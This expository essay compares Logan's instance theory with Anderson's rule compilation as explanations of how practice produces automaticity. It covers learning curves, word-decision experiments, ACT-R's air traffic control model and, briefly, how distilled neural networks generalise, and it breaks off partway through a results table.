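# Instance Theory and Rule Compilation: Two Accounts of How Practice Produces Automaticity

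## Automaticity and the two explanations of it

Automaticity is the fast, low-effort performance of a task that a person reaches through practice. Learning to add is the standard example. A four-year-old can work out 3 + 2 by raising three fingers on one hand and two on the other, then counting them all. Some years later, the same child answers "five" right away. Instance theory and rule compilation are two explanations of this change.

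An observer can see part of the shift to automaticity when children learn to add. Krenger, Bagnoud and Thevenot (2026), in *The Evolution of Finger Counting Strategies in Addition*, filmed 207 Swiss children doing sums twice a year, from the age of four and a half to seven and a half. Usually, the children first counted every raised finger, and later counted through both numbers in a single unbroken count. They then learned a shortcut, which for 3 + 2 means starting at "three" and adding only "four, five". Once children stop using their fingers, a camera picks up much less. A child may now remember that 3 + 2 is 5, or may still be counting, silently and very fast.

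Psychologists have two main explanations of automaticity, and both apply to far more than arithmetic. Gordon Logan argues that practiced people retrieve answers they stored on earlier occasions instead of computing them. John Anderson argues that they still run a procedure, but that practice has reduced it to fewer, more specialized steps.

Many writers associate automaticity with more than speed and low effort, including running without conscious awareness and outside the person's control. Moors (2016), in *Automaticity*, reviewed the usual features and found that they do not reliably occur together. Moors therefore prefers to call one process more automatic than another rather than classify each as automatic or not. Logan instead defined automatic performance as performance from memory, whether it occurs on the tenth trial or the ten-thousandth. Moors objects that this definition includes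 an explanation that has not been tested enough. The objection is fair, and defining automaticity by speed and low effort leaves the explanation open.

### From attention to memory and rules

When Logan and Anderson were developing their theories, automaticity was commonly explained in terms of attention. A beginner has to give scarce attention to every step, and practice gradually removes the need for it. Much of the support came from visual search. *Controlled and Automatic Human Information Processing* (Shiffrin and Schneider, 1977) distinguished an effortful search, which checks items one after another, from an automatic detection that hardly slows down when there are more items to check. In one experiment, four people looked for consonants from one half of the alphabet among consonants from the other half. Over 1,500 trials, their hit rate rose from just over 50% to about 90%. When the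 experimenters later swapped the two sets of letters, performance fell below the level of complete beginners, and the participants needed about 2,100 trials to regain a hit rate that had first taken them about 900.

Shiffrin and Schneider concluded that the practiced letters had come to attract attention, so they got in the way once they became distractors. Whatever the mechanism, people had become better at finding certain letters rather than simply better at searching.

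In *Toward an Instance Theory of Automatization* (1988), the psychologist Gordon Logan accepted that explanation for visual search but rejected the general view that automatization is a withdrawal of attention. Other researchers had found that attention limited performance even on tasks thought to be automatic. The view also describes only an outcome, and critics had pointed out that it is empty until someone specifies how the learning works. Logan proposed that beginners are slow mainly because they lack knowledge, not because they lack attention.

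In Logan's theory, the learner starts with an initial algorithm, a slow, general method such as counting that works on any problem of the same kind. Each time the learner attends to a problem, the encounter leaves its own memory trace, an instance, which records the goal, the problem, how the learner interpreted it and the response. Attending to the problem again retrieves those traces while the algorithm also starts to run, and whichever finishes first supplies the answer. The more traces there are, the more likely memory is to finish first. Eventually the learner may rely on memory alone, though the algorithm remains available, just as an adult can still add by counting. Only the store of past answers grows with practice. Logan wrote that "the algorithm stays the same and so does memory retrieval." He offered this as a kind of null hypothesis, to find out how much of the benefit of practice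 a growing memory could explain by itself, and did not think it literally true of every task.

In Anderson's theory, practice changes the procedure. Anderson (1982), in *Acquisition of Cognitive Skill*, began by observing that instructions seldom spell out a procedure. A learner first holds them as facts and uses general problem-solving habits to interpret them step by step, which is slow and strains working memory. With practice the learner turns the facts into production rules, which are IF-THEN units of procedural knowledge that fire when their conditions match the current situation: IF the goal is to form the plural of a noun, THEN say the noun plus "s". Further practice compiles these rules, merging steps that regularly follow one another and building in the facts they use. Anderson recorded a geometry student who, on first needing the side-angle-side postulate for a proof, kept rereading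 it, lost track of what he had already worked out and matched its parts to the diagram one at a time. A few problems later he guessed almost at sight that the postulate applied, without reciting it. Anderson took the change as a sign of compilation. He built the theory into a computer model called ACT, and most later experiments test its successor, ACT-R.

### The power law of practice

Both theories had to account for one regularity. Practice brings large gains at first and ever smaller ones later, in tasks as different as rolling cigars and proving theorems. The power law of practice puts this as a formula:

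RT = a + bN^(-c)

Here RT is the response time and N the number of practice trials. The constant a is the floor, the time that remains however long a person practices, perhaps because they still have to perceive the problem and produce a response. The constant b is the difference between the response time on the first trial and that floor, which is the most that practice can save. The exponent c is the rate of learning. If a task has a floor of 500 milliseconds, a b of 2,000 and a c of 0.5, the first trial takes 2,500 milliseconds, the fourth 1,500, the sixteenth 1,000 and the hundredth 700. The response time falls by 1,000 milliseconds over the three trials after the first, but by only 800 over the next 96.

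By the 1980s, theorists rejected any theory of skill that could not produce the power law's curve. The law has since lost some of its standing, and Evans, Brown and colleagues (2018), in *Refining the Law of Practice*, trace the problem to averaging. In 1981, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom found that a power function fit 15 sets of data better than an exponential every time, but they had pooled the participants. Everyone in a group contributes to the early gains but only the slow learners contribute to the late ones, so the pooled curve has a long tail that may not appear in any individual's curve. When researchers refitted 17 data sets one person at a time, most people's curves were closer to an exponential, in which each trial removes a constant share of the remaining room for improvement. An exponential with a slow start fit better still in most of the tasks that Evans and colleagues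 examined. The power law is therefore a fair summary of how groups speed up, but an unreliable basis for conclusions about what happens within one learner.

Even a perfect power law would not choose between Logan and Anderson, because both derive it. In Logan's theory each additional trace improves the odds of a quick retrieval, by less and less as traces accumulate. In Anderson's, compilation removes a constant proportion of the remaining steps, and the merged rules then run faster each time they fire. Give either theorist a set of average response times on practiced problems, and he can fit it. (Logan did derive a further prediction, about how the spread of the times should shrink, that he believed no rival theory shared.)

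The same difficulty arises with 3 + 2 itself. Silent counting takes about 125 milliseconds per unit. When adults add two numbers no larger than four, their response times still rise with the size of the sum, but sometimes by as little as 20 to 40 milliseconds. Díaz-Barriga Yáñez, Longo and colleagues (2023), in *Neural evidence for procedural automatization during cognitive development*, describe two possible explanations. Adults could be counting very fast, or they could be retrieving answers from memory, if larger sums are harder to retrieve because more problems share the same answer. Since response times had not settled the question, they scanned the brains of 128 people between the age of eight and adulthood. In eight- and nine-year-olds, many of whom still count, a region in the parietal lobe responded to the size of the sum. This response was stronger in older participants, but only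 for these very small sums. If retrieval had replaced counting, we would expect the response to weaken. The finding favors faster counting, though the study compared different people at different ages rather than following the same children as they grew up.

### What a new problem reveals

Problems that the learner has never practiced distinguish the two explanations better. Psychologists call the effect of practice on such problems transfer. Suppose a child has answered 3 + 2, 4 + 3 and a few other sums hundreds of times, and now meets 6 + 3. If practice only stored answers, the child has none stored for 6 + 3 and will have to count at the old speed. If practice improved the counting procedure, the child should solve 6 + 3 faster than before, because the procedure doesn't depend on the particular numbers practiced.

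The practice schedule matters as well as the test. Moors distinguishes practicing a procedure on the same items from practicing it on changing items. In the simplest version of Logan's theory, if no item repeats, there are no past answers to retrieve, so any speed-up must have another source.

A new problem can also reverse a practiced one, so that someone who has practiced producing B when given A must produce A when given B. Taatgen and Wallach (2002), in *Whether Skill Acquisition is Rule or Instance Based*, explain how such reversals help distinguish the two accounts. A stored instance contains A and B together, so either can retrieve the other, and performance should be nearly as good in the reversed direction. A production rule runs from its condition to its action, so a person given only B cannot use the rule IF A THEN B. Better performance in the practiced direction, called directional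 asymmetry, therefore counts as evidence for rules.

None of these tests clearly separates the two accounts, partly because compiled rules can become as narrow as memories. In an example of Anderson's, a person who often dials Mary's telephone number begins with rules that could dial any number, fetching the digits from memory. Repetition merges the steps and builds in the digits, until the result amounts to the rule "IF the goal is to dial Mary's number, THEN dial 432-2815." This rule would not transfer to other numbers, and in an experiment it would be hard to distinguish from one of Logan's instances. A failure of transfer therefore does not refute Anderson unless, under his theory, the rule should have stayed general in that task.

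Success on new problems is ambiguous too, because people can adapt a stored case to a neighboring problem. A child who remembers that 6 + 2 is 8 needs one more step to get 6 + 3. Logan's version of the theory left this out for simplicity and treated every different problem as entirely separate in memory. Taatgen and Wallach conclude that researchers can't use transfer as evidence against instance theory until they have ruled out that the new answers follow easily from the old ones. The distance between the new problem and the practiced ones is therefore part of the evidence. The learner's mistakes are too, because someone who adapts the answer to a neighboring problem will tend to err toward that answer.

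The difference between learning a procedure and memorizing its outputs is behavioral. A learner has learned the procedure if it can answer unseen problems correctly, and about as quickly as practiced ones, across the range where the original slow method works. It has memorized the outputs if its quick, correct answers are limited to the practiced problems or ones close to them. A learner can do some of both, and the useful question is usually how far the quick answers extend beyond the practiced problems.

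### The same question about a trained network

Some methods for training neural networks also turn a slow process into a quick one. Amplification means getting better answers from a model by letting it split a question into parts, use copies of itself to answer them and combine the results. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed it for tasks too complicated for a person to judge directly. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) defines the amplified system as a human who answers a question with access to the model. Either way, the process is slow because each hard question requires answering many smaller ones. Distillation makes it fast by training a model, the student, to reproduce directly the output of a slower or larger process, the teacher. The trainers can then amplify the student and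 repeat the cycle.

On questions like those in its training, the student can answer as well as the teacher in a fraction of the time. As with a practiced child's quick "five", this doesn't show how it produced the answer. It may have learned something that works like the teacher's procedure, or it may have stored many answers and learned to interpolate between them to some extent. We can again test which it learned by giving it unseen problems, in particular out-of-distribution inputs, which differ systematically from the training data, for example by being longer. A child who has no stored answer for 6 + 3 can still count, slowly but correctly, whereas a student network running without its teacher may have no slow method to go back to. It will normally return an answer anyway, in the same form and at the same speed as its correct ones.

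## Repeated words: automaticity as a race between memories

Remembering an answer saves time only if retrieval finishes before the initial algorithm does. Instance theory must therefore explain how long retrieval takes and why it should get faster with practice. Logan based his explanation on a few assumptions about memory. He then tested it by having people decide whether strings of letters were words, a task that requires much less computation than addition.

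One assumption, obligatory encoding, is that attending to something is enough to store it, whether or not the person means to remember it. Research on incidental learning supports this, since people who were not trying to learn a set of items usually score closer on memory tests to people who were trying than to chance. How well they store an item still depends on how much attention they give it, and someone doing a second task at the same time remembers less.

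The companion assumption, obligatory retrieval, is that attending to something is also enough to call up whatever the person has come to associate with it. The best-known evidence is the Stroop effect, in which people are slow to name the color of a word's ink when the word names another color. Daniel Kahneman and Avishai Henik found that attention affects this interference. They showed people two words, one colored and one black, and had them name the color. An irrelevant color name interfered much more when it was the colored word, which people had to attend to, than when it was the black one.

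Logan also assumed that every encounter with a problem leaves a separate trace. Many theories of the time held instead that practice strengthens a single link between the problem and its answer. The two ideas are hard to distinguish using response times alone, but assuming separate traces makes the learning curve simple to derive.

### Why more traces mean faster answers

Suppose the time to retrieve a trace varies randomly, retrieval of all an item's traces starts at once, and the first trace retrieved determines the response. Adding traces then makes a fast response more likely, even though no single retrieval gets faster. Each added trace helps less than the one before, because the fastest retrieval is already quick and a new trace is less likely to be retrieved sooner.

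Let F(t) be the chance that one retrieval has finished by time t. The chance that it hasn't is 1 - F(t). If there are N traces and they don't influence one another, the chance that none has finished by time t is

[1 - F(t)]^N

To get from here to a learning curve, we need to know how the retrieval times vary. Logan used the Weibull distribution, a flexible family of curves in which

1 - F(t) = exp[-(t/s)^k]

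Here s is a scale in milliseconds, which stretches or squeezes the whole curve, and k determines its shape. With k = 1, the shortest times are the most common. With k around 3.6, the curve is close to a symmetrical bell. In between, it looks like most response-time data, with a sharp edge on the fast side and a long tail on the slow side. Raising the expression to the power N gives

[1 - F(t)]^N = exp[-N(t/s)^k] = exp[-(t/(s × N^(-1/k)))^k]

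This is the Weibull formula with the same k, but with the scale multiplied by N^(-1/k). The distribution's mean, standard deviation and percentiles all shrink by this factor, so each follows a power law with exponent c = 1/k. Real response times also include the floor.

For example, take k = 2 and s = 1,000 ms:

| Traces (N) | Mean retrieval time | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 886 ms | 463 ms |
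| 4 | 443 ms | 232 ms |
| 16 | 222 ms | 116 ms |

With k = 2, quadrupling the number of traces halves both the mean and the standard deviation. Going from one trace to four reduces the mean by 443 ms, while the next twelve traces together reduce it by only half as much. Logan also predicted that the standard deviation should fall at the same rate as the mean.

The initial algorithm also runs in this race. Its finishing times may not resemble those of memory, so the derivation no longer holds exactly, and Logan simulated the race to find out how much this matters. He paired nine versions of the algorithm, averaging between 350 and 450 ms, with two versions of memory, in which a single retrieval averaged 400 or 500 ms. On the tenth presentation of an item, for example, the simulation drew one time for the algorithm and nine for the traces of earlier presentations, and took the shortest. The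 algorithm won 21% of the races after 16 presentations and 16% after 32. Memory won much more often when retrieval was faster. At 16 presentations, the faster version won 90% of its races and the slower one 68%.

Power curves still fit the simulated times closely, with the same exponent for the mean and the standard deviation, but that exponent now depended on the algorithm as well as on memory. It ranged from 0.16 to 0.55, whereas memory alone would have produced about 0.30. The simulations also show how a difference between algorithms that matters early in practice can fade even if the algorithms don't improve. The slowest algorithms were 97 ms slower than the fastest on the first presentation but only 15 ms slower on the 32nd, because by then memory was supplying most of the answers in both cases.

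Sixteen presentations is very few compared with the thousands of trials in Shiffrin and Schneider's search experiments. Logan thought much of the discrepancy came from how researchers counted practice. In his theory, automaticity depends on how often a person has met each item, and a session that spreads its trials over many items adds few traces to any of them. Arrays of letters may also be hard to remember. In addition, Shiffrin and Schneider considered automatization complete only when extra items no longer slowed the search at all, whereas Logan's theory has no point of completion because every encounter adds a trace.

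### The trouble with the Weibull

Logan chose the Weibull for a mathematical reason. Averages of large samples tend toward the normal distribution whatever the samples look like, and a similar theorem applies to the smallest value in a sample. In 1988 he took this to mean that the fastest of many retrievals would follow a Weibull distribution as long as retrieval times are positive, which they have to be.

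That was too broad. *Weibull Renewal Processes* gives a sufficient condition, that F(t) grows like some power of t very close to zero. The lognormal distribution also looks much like response-time data, but it has too few extremely short times to meet this condition. A theorem about very large samples is also of limited help with a learning curve that falls mostly in the first few trials. If N grew without limit, every retrieval time would shrink to the minimum, leaving no distribution to observe. The Weibull appears only if we keep magnifying the times as they shrink.

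The mathematical psychologist Hans Colonius challenged the argument in 1995. The connection between the Weibull and the power law is secure in the other direction, because if the mean follows an exact power law for every number of traces, starting from one, then the retrieval times must be Weibull. But this makes the power law a premise, so Logan can't also claim to have deduced it from the way memory works.

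In *Shapes of Reaction-Time Distributions and Shapes of Learning Curves*, Logan (1992) assumed the Weibull outright and tested how well it fitted whole distributions of response times, from the first trial to the last. He also simulated traces that differ in how quickly they tend to come to mind, which seems more realistic than identical traces. Even when the scale, shape and minimum time varied from trace to trace, the mean and standard deviation of response times closely approximated power curves. The prediction is therefore fairly robust in practice, even though it does not follow from the three assumptions about memory alone.

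### Words and nonwords

The first experiment tested whether practice on particular words helps with those words or with words in general. Logan showed 24 people strings of four letters, and they pressed one key for a word and another for a nonword. He had made the nonwords by changing one letter of a real word. In one condition, the same ten words and ten nonwords appeared once in each of 16 blocks. In the other, each block contained ten new words and ten new nonwords. Nobody told the participants that some items would repeat.

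People became much faster on the repeated items and only slightly faster on the new ones. According to the fitted curves, response time fell from about 586 ms on the first presentation to 498 ms on the sixteenth for repeated words, and from 698 to 527 ms for repeated nonwords. If people had only become better at telling words from nonwords, they should have sped up just as much on the new items.

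People rejected nonwords faster when they were repeated, and a memory of having seen that particular string and pressed the "nonword" key would help them do so. Nonwords have no entry in a person's mental vocabulary that practice could make easier to reach. A general feeling of familiarity can't explain the gains either, because it should make a nonword harder to reject.

People might also have answered "nonword" by default whenever they failed to recognize a word. As they got faster at the repeated words, they could have given up sooner on everything else. Logan's second experiment, with 26 people, ruled this out by mixing new and repeated items in the same block, with some strings appearing once and others two, four, six, eight or ten times. A faster default response would have helped new and repeated nonwords equally, but the repeated ones still had an advantage.

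That design had its own flaw, because a string shown ten times in a block also had shorter gaps between showings than one shown less often. In the third experiment, strings appeared in one, two, four, eight or sixteen consecutive blocks, which kept the average spacing the same however often a string was repeated. The average gap between repetitions was 12 items for half of the 32 participants and 24 for the other half. Repetition helped as before, and the spacing made no detectable difference.

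Together, the experiments provide strong evidence that the learning was specific to the items, but weaker evidence for the race. Logan fitted power curves to the means and standard deviations in eight sets of data and required the two to share an exponent. The curves fit about as well as they did without this restriction, which he took as confirmation. But the data often constrained the exponent only weakly. For the nonwords in the first experiment, the best separate exponents were 0.33 for the mean and 0.97 for the standard deviation, yet using 0.56 for both raised the typical error only from 10.9 to 12.2 ms. If such different exponents and a shared one fit almost equally well, a good fit with a shared exponent is weak evidence for the race.

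The shared exponents ranged from 0.56 to 1.62. Three of the eight were above 1, which under the derivation means a k below 1. Retrieval times would then be concentrated near their minimum, unlike ordinary response-time data. Small samples may explain this, since a slightly different estimate of the floor can change the exponent substantially.

Logan argued that these results rule out explanations of this task based on general procedures, including Anderson's. They do rule out a procedure that works equally well on any string, but they may not rule out a very narrow rule, such as IF the string is "lamp" THEN press the "word" key, which would be as specific as the rule for dialing Mary's number. Logan replied that compilation merges a series of steps, and recognizing a word has no obvious series of steps. But Anderson's theory also included a mechanism that strengthens rules with use, and Logan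 acknowledged that strengthening can produce item-specific learning.

### One trace per encounter, or one strong link

The fifth experiment tested whether practice leaves separate memory traces or strengthens existing ones. A person might see the string "plint" many times, alternating between deciding whether it is a word (it isn't) and whether it can be pronounced (it can). In some strength theories, such as Walter Schneider's, the effects of the two answers cancel out, so the person learns little from the practice. If each encounter leaves its own trace, the traces still conflict and so don't speed up the response much. But because all the traces remain in memory, the person should be able to judge how often the string has appeared.

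Logan trained 48 people on words, pronounceable nonwords and unpronounceable strings, each of which they saw between one and sixteen times. Half the people answered the same question throughout, and the other half alternated between questions. Afterward, everyone estimated how often each of these strings and some new ones had appeared.

Among people who began with the word question, alternating between questions reduced the benefit of repetition. The loss was largest for pronounceable nonwords, the only strings whose correct answer changed with the question, but it also occurred for real words, where both answers are yes. This fits Logan's idea that a trace records how the person interpreted the item as well as the response. People who had alternated estimated how often items had appeared as well as those who had not, and if anything slightly better. They had therefore kept a record of the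 encounters, even though it did little to speed their responses.

This counts against theories in which one interpretation erases the other. It doesn't exclude a theory with both a strength that governs speed and separate traces that people consult when asked about frequency. Logan answered that separate traces can explain both speed and frequency judgments, so a second mechanism would be superfluous without evidence that it was at work. Another problem was that, in the half of the experiment where people began with the pronunciation question, alternating made no reliable difference to the speed-up, so there was no contrast between speed and memory to explain.

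Separate traces may also explain why people remember so little of what they do automatically, such as pulling away from a traffic light. Logan compared the traces to trees in a forest. The more trees there are, the easier it is to find the forest and the harder it is to find one particular tree. Responding quickly to a familiar item is like finding the forest, because any trace will do. Recalling one occasion means picking out a single trace from many similar ones. Similarly, people are faster to confirm that a common word is a word, but they are better at recognizing a rare word as one they saw earlier in an experiment.

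### Testing the whole distribution

Means and standard deviations had provided a lenient test, and the full distribution of response times offered a stricter one. If the race model is right, the fastest and slowest responses should all speed up with practice along power curves with the same exponent, c. The distribution should be a Weibull that shrinks with practice but keeps the same shape parameter, k. And c should equal 1/k, so that a single number determines both the spread of a person's times and the curve of their learning. This last prediction was the boldest, because other theories make separate assumptions about learning and random variation, and nothing in them ties the two numbers together.

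Logan tested these predictions on twelve sets of data, none of them involving word decisions. Six came from 36 people who verified alphabet arithmetic in a single session. The other six came from four people who spent twelve sessions reporting the number of dots in recurring patterns. He fitted the same formula to each set, adjusting only three numbers: a scale, a minimum time and k. On average, the formula accounted for 97.5% of the variation across 30 points for alphabet arithmetic and 94% across 120 points for the dots. In both tasks the average k was very close to 2.

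The separate predictions did less well:

| Prediction | Alphabet arithmetic | Dot patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Same exponent c for fast and slow responses | Rose from 0.58 (fastest) to 0.88 (slowest) | Fell from 1.08 to 0.53 |
| Same shape k throughout practice | Fell from 1.32 to 1.01 | Fell from 1.37 to 0.99 |
| k equal to 1/c | k = 1.20, 1/c = 1.50 | k = 1.01, 1/c = 1.44 |

The trends in the first row run in opposite directions, though neither was statistically significant. The change in k was significant for the dots and narrowly missed significance for alphabet arithmetic. In the last row, the mismatch was significant for alphabet arithmetic but not for the dots, so Logan counted the dots as a success there. But the mismatch was larger for the dots, and it missed significance only because it varied more across the six data sets.

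Logan suggested several reasons for the failures. Some of the estimates rested on only five or six points. People were also still counting on many of the early trials, and when he left out the first three sessions of the dot task, the typical error of the three-number formula fell from 148 to 53 ms. Finally, the theory ignores random variation in the time taken to see the problem and press the key. Simulations that added this variation could reproduce the pattern of failures. For the dots, however, Logan also had to assume that seeing and pressing got faster with practice, and he found the settings by trial and error. The simulations therefore show only that the results don't rule out the theory.

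The distributions were more useful for testing rival theories. Anderson had pointed out that his own theory could produce a shrinking standard deviation if response times followed the exponential distribution. But the mean of an exponential equals its standard deviation, while in real data the mean is typically three to five times as large. Another possibility is that there is no race, and people use either the algorithm or memory on each trial, with memory gradually taking over. In the middle of practice, the data would then mix slow and fast responses, so the spread should grow before it shrinks. Brian Compton and Logan looked for this pattern in the alphabet arithmetic data and found evidence against it. The question remained open, however, because Rickard later found that neither the mean nor the standard deviation followed a power law across all of practice on invented arithmetic problems.

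Logan built his distributions by averaging each percentile over the participants, so the warning about pooled learning curves applies here too. Marinelli, Angelelli and colleagues (2021) provide some evidence from individuals in *Ability to Consolidate Instances as a Proxy for the Association Among Reading*. They gave 125 Italian fifth graders a new paper-and-pencil task that could be solved by an algorithm or, with practice, from memory. Power curves fit the progress of individual children as well as the group. The curves also predicted how well a child did on schoolwork that depends on knowing particular items, such as multiplication tables, but not on work that depends on applying a rule, such as spelling made-up words by their sound. This is what we would expect if storing instances is a separate ability, though such a correlation can't show that separate traces were racing in the children's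 memory.

### Untrained items and the limits of the theory

Logan predicted that transfer to new items and situations would be poor. This prediction does not depend on the Weibull distribution or the exact shape of the learning curve, and it could fail even if the theory fit every learning curve perfectly.

It also gave him a way to diagnose automaticity, which he defined as performance from memory. Logan proposed comparing how well a person does on trained and untrained items. If they do clearly better on the trained items, they are probably drawing on stored instances. Speed and ease are not enough to show this, because a skilled person may have a fast algorithm instead. Logan noted that the test requires knowing what the person has practiced. This is easy to arrange with strings of letters in a laboratory, but often impossible with a skill like reading, which people learned before the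 experiment.

Performance on the new items in the first experiment improved a little, even though none of them repeated. Logan cited this, along with other people's experiments, as evidence that the algorithm may get better with practice. He suspected that some of the improvement might also come from instances. A new problem may remind someone of an approach that worked on a similar one, and they may switch to it. People may also divide up their experience differently from the experimenter. A person who decides that a trout is a fish might store the event as another encounter with "fish" rather than a first encounter with "trout". That memory would then help them when they judge whether a salmon is a fish.

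Logan was addressing a result from Schneider and Fisk, who trained people to search for members of a category and found fairly good transfer to new members, ranging from 60% to 90%. Storing encounters under the category name, such as "fish", would explain this. But if researchers can decide after the fact what counts as the same item, hardly any pattern of transfer could refute the theory. To predict transfer in advance, the theory would need an account of which traces are similar enough to help with a new problem.

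Logan thought it likely that "humans can learn in more than one way." He compared choosing between theories of learning to choosing between statistical tests, which should depend on whether their assumptions fit the case. He wrote that Anderson's theory would apply better where people learn general procedures than where they learn specific responses to specific items.

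## Air traffic control: automaticity as compiled rules

Logan expected Anderson's theory to apply best where people learn a general procedure. Landing planes in a simulated control tower fits that description, because the planes, the weather and the free runways keep changing while the steps stay much the same. Taatgen and Lee's *Production Compilation* (2003) describes a computer model that starts this task with instructions and some general rules for following them, then speeds up with practice much as people do. They built it in ACT-R, a cognitive architecture, which is a program that simulates the parts of the mind that stay the same from task to task. Researchers add a learner's knowledge of a particular task, run the program and compare its response times with people's.

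### Facts and rules

ACT-R has two long-term memories. Declarative memory holds facts, such as a sum or the position of a menu on a screen. Each fact has a level of activation, which rises with frequent or recent use and otherwise decays. Higher activation makes retrieval faster. Procedural memory holds production rules. Taatgen writes in a shorter article, also called *Production Compilation*, that people can consciously inspect their facts but not their rules. A fact has an effect only when one rule requests it from memory and another acts on it.

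Following an instruction is slow. Suppose a learner knows that landing a plane begins with looking at Hold Level 1, the part of the screen that lists the planes ready to land. The learner must retrieve that instruction, interpret it as a call to shift attention, retrieve the position of Hold Level 1 and only then move their eyes. The retrievals can't overlap because memory supplies one fact at a time. The rules that interpret instructions also work in small steps because they have to suit any task.

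Anderson thought it made sense to begin with facts anyway, because rules control behavior directly and a bad one can do a lot of damage. He imagined telling a gullible child that if you want something, you can assume it has happened. A child who stored this as a fact would soon run into a contradiction and discard it, but one who acquired it as a rule would treat every goal as already achieved and never try to do anything.

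### From two mechanisms to one

In 1982 Anderson attributed compilation to two processes, composition and proceduralization. In the example of Mary's telephone number, composition merges the rules for dialing successive digits into one rule, which still works for any number because it looks the digits up. Proceduralization then removes the lookup by building Mary's digits into the rule.

Anderson suspected that composition was the faster process. In experiments by Abraham Luchins, students solved geometry problems by proving that two triangles were congruent. They then tended to use the same method on a problem with a much simpler solution, which students without the practice were more likely to find. About six practice problems can produce a strong effect of this kind, whereas letter search takes hundreds of trials to become automatic. Anderson concluded that the mind merges steps readily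 but commits to particular items only when they keep recurring.

One difficulty was deciding which rules should merge. A child doing sums in class might hear the teacher's footsteps between two steps of an addition, and simple composition would then produce a useless rule about adding and footsteps. Anderson therefore allowed rules to merge only if they served connected goals. But ACT*, the architecture he developed from the wider theory, could still learn faulty rules in too many ways. Some of these rules sent the program into an endless loop, and others made it stop too early. By 1998 Anderson had abandoned this form of compilation, partly because of the faulty rules and partly for lack of evidence.

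A competing architecture, Allen Newell's Soar, used a single mechanism called chunking. Whenever Soar resolved an impasse, it summarized the successful processing in a new rule. Some of these rules were too general. Both Soar and ACT* also tended to build larger and larger rules.

Taatgen recounts in *Skill Acquisition* that ACT-R therefore had no plausible way of learning new rules when he began working with it. During a sabbatical in 1999 he developed production compilation, which in one operation merges two successive rules into one and builds the fact retrieved between them into the new rule. It allows each rule to request at most one fact from declarative memory.

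Taatgen and Lee illustrate this limit with the addition of three numbers. A learner might retrieve the sum of the first two, then retrieve the sum of that result and the third, then report the answer. ACT* or Soar could compress these steps into a rule that adds any three numbers in one step, which people generally can't do even after long practice. Production compilation can remove a retrieval only by building the retrieved result into the new rule, so practice on 1 + 2 + 3 ends in a rule that produces 6 for those three numbers only. Taatgen and Lee suggest that people probably acquire such a rule for 1 + 2 + 3 but not for 9 + 3 + 4, which comes up too rarely.

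### One compilation, step by step

Take the learner who has just retrieved the instruction to look at Hold Level 1. Two general rules now fire in succession:

- IF you have an instruction to attend to some place, THEN ask memory where that place is.
- IF memory has supplied a location, THEN move your eyes there.

Between them, memory supplies the fact that Hold Level 1 is at the bottom left of the screen. Compilation deletes the request from one rule and the wait for an answer from the other, and writes in the answer:

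- IF you have an instruction to attend to Hold Level 1, THEN move your eyes to the bottom left.

The learner still has to retrieve the instruction. But the merged rule regularly fires just after the general rule that fetches instructions, so these two can merge as well:

- IF you have to land a plane, THEN move your eyes to the bottom left.

The learner now needs one rule instead of three rules and two retrievals. In ACT-R, a rule takes about 50 milliseconds to fire, while retrieving a weak fact can take around 350, so most of the time saved comes from skipping the retrievals.

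Two rules cannot merge if the second depends on new information from outside. If one rule directs the eyes to a word and the next responds to that word, a merged rule would have to respond before the word had been read. ACT-R would then be hallucinating the word, as Anderson and colleagues (2004) put it in *An Integrated Theory of the Mind*. Such steps therefore stay separate however much a person practices.

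### How a new rule takes over

The merged rule joins its parents rather than replacing them, and it has to compete with them. Anderson and colleagues give each rule a utility:

U = PG - C

Here P is the estimated chance that using the rule will achieve the goal, G is the value of the goal and C is the expected cost, usually in time. ACT-R picks the matching rule with the highest utility, after adding random noise.

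A new rule starts with P at zero, so at first it is never chosen. Each time its parents fire together again, ACT-R re-creates the rule and closes 5% of the remaining gap between its P and that of the first parent. The gap is half closed after 14 repetitions and 90% closed after 45. The cost estimate catches up similarly. Eventually noise leads ACT-R to try the new rule, and if it is quicker, ACT-R comes to choose it most of the time. A rule compiled from a pair that fired together once by accident, like the sum and the footsteps, would have almost no effect.

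Merging alone would speed people up along the wrong curve, or so it seemed in 1982. If every repetition merged all the rules in pairs, a task of 64 steps would take 32 on the next trial, then 16, then 8. This is an exponential, and Anderson needed a power law. He argued that merging slows down because larger rules need more information active in working memory at once. The requirement multiplies with each round of merging, while practice raises activation much more gradually. The number of rounds then grows only with the logarithm of practice. Suppose each halving takes four times as much practice as the one before. The task has 64 steps on trial 1, 32 on trial 4, 16 on trial 16 and 8 on trial 64, which is a power law:

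steps = 64 × N^(-0.5)

Strengthening also makes each remaining step faster. Every use of a rule adds to its strength, but the contribution fades. If a use i trials ago contributes in proportion to i^(-d), where d is between 0 and 1, total strength after N trials grows approximately as N^(1-d) for large N. The time to select a rule is inversely proportional to its strength, so it falls as N^(d-1). Multiplying the number of steps by the time per step gives another power law, apart from the floor.

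Strengthening follows fairly naturally from what psychologists know about forgetting. The argument about working memory looks more like an adjustment to make an exponential curve fit the accepted shape. That adjustment may not have been needed, since Evans and colleagues later found that most individuals' learning curves are closer to exponentials.

### Learning to land planes

Phillip Ackerman and Ruth Kanfer had 65 undergraduates play the air traffic control game for 18 trials of ten minutes each. A new plane joined a queue about every seven seconds. Players used four keys to bring planes into one of 12 holding positions, move them down through three levels and land them from the lowest, Hold Level 1. The wind direction determined which of the four runways were usable. Wind speed, ground conditions and the type of plane determined whether a short runway was long enough. Players gained 50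 points for landing a plane, lost 10 for breaking a rule and lost 100 for letting a plane run out of fuel.

Taatgen and Lee gave their model no rules specific to this game. Its general rules let it direct attention to part of the screen, store what was there, move a cursor, press a key, compare two items and switch goals. It held the instructions for the game as facts. Landing a plane on the long runway took ten instructions, including ones to press Enter to select the plane and then check the wind. With practice, the model acquired a rule that pressed Enter and moved the eyes to the wind display at the same time, without retrieving either instruction.

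They ran the model five times with every ACT-R setting at its default and compared the average with the students' first ten trials. In the table, r² measures how closely the two sets of results rise and fall together, with 1 as a perfect match.

| Measure | r² | Main mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Planes landed per trial | 0.97 | Model better than the students at first |
| Time to land a plane | 0.98 | Small |
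| Time to bring in a plane from the queue | 0.91 | Model slower after the first trial |
| Time to move a plane between levels | Not given | Model much slower after the first trial |
| Time per keystroke while landing | 0.87 | Model slower to find and select a plane, slightly faster with the arrow keys |

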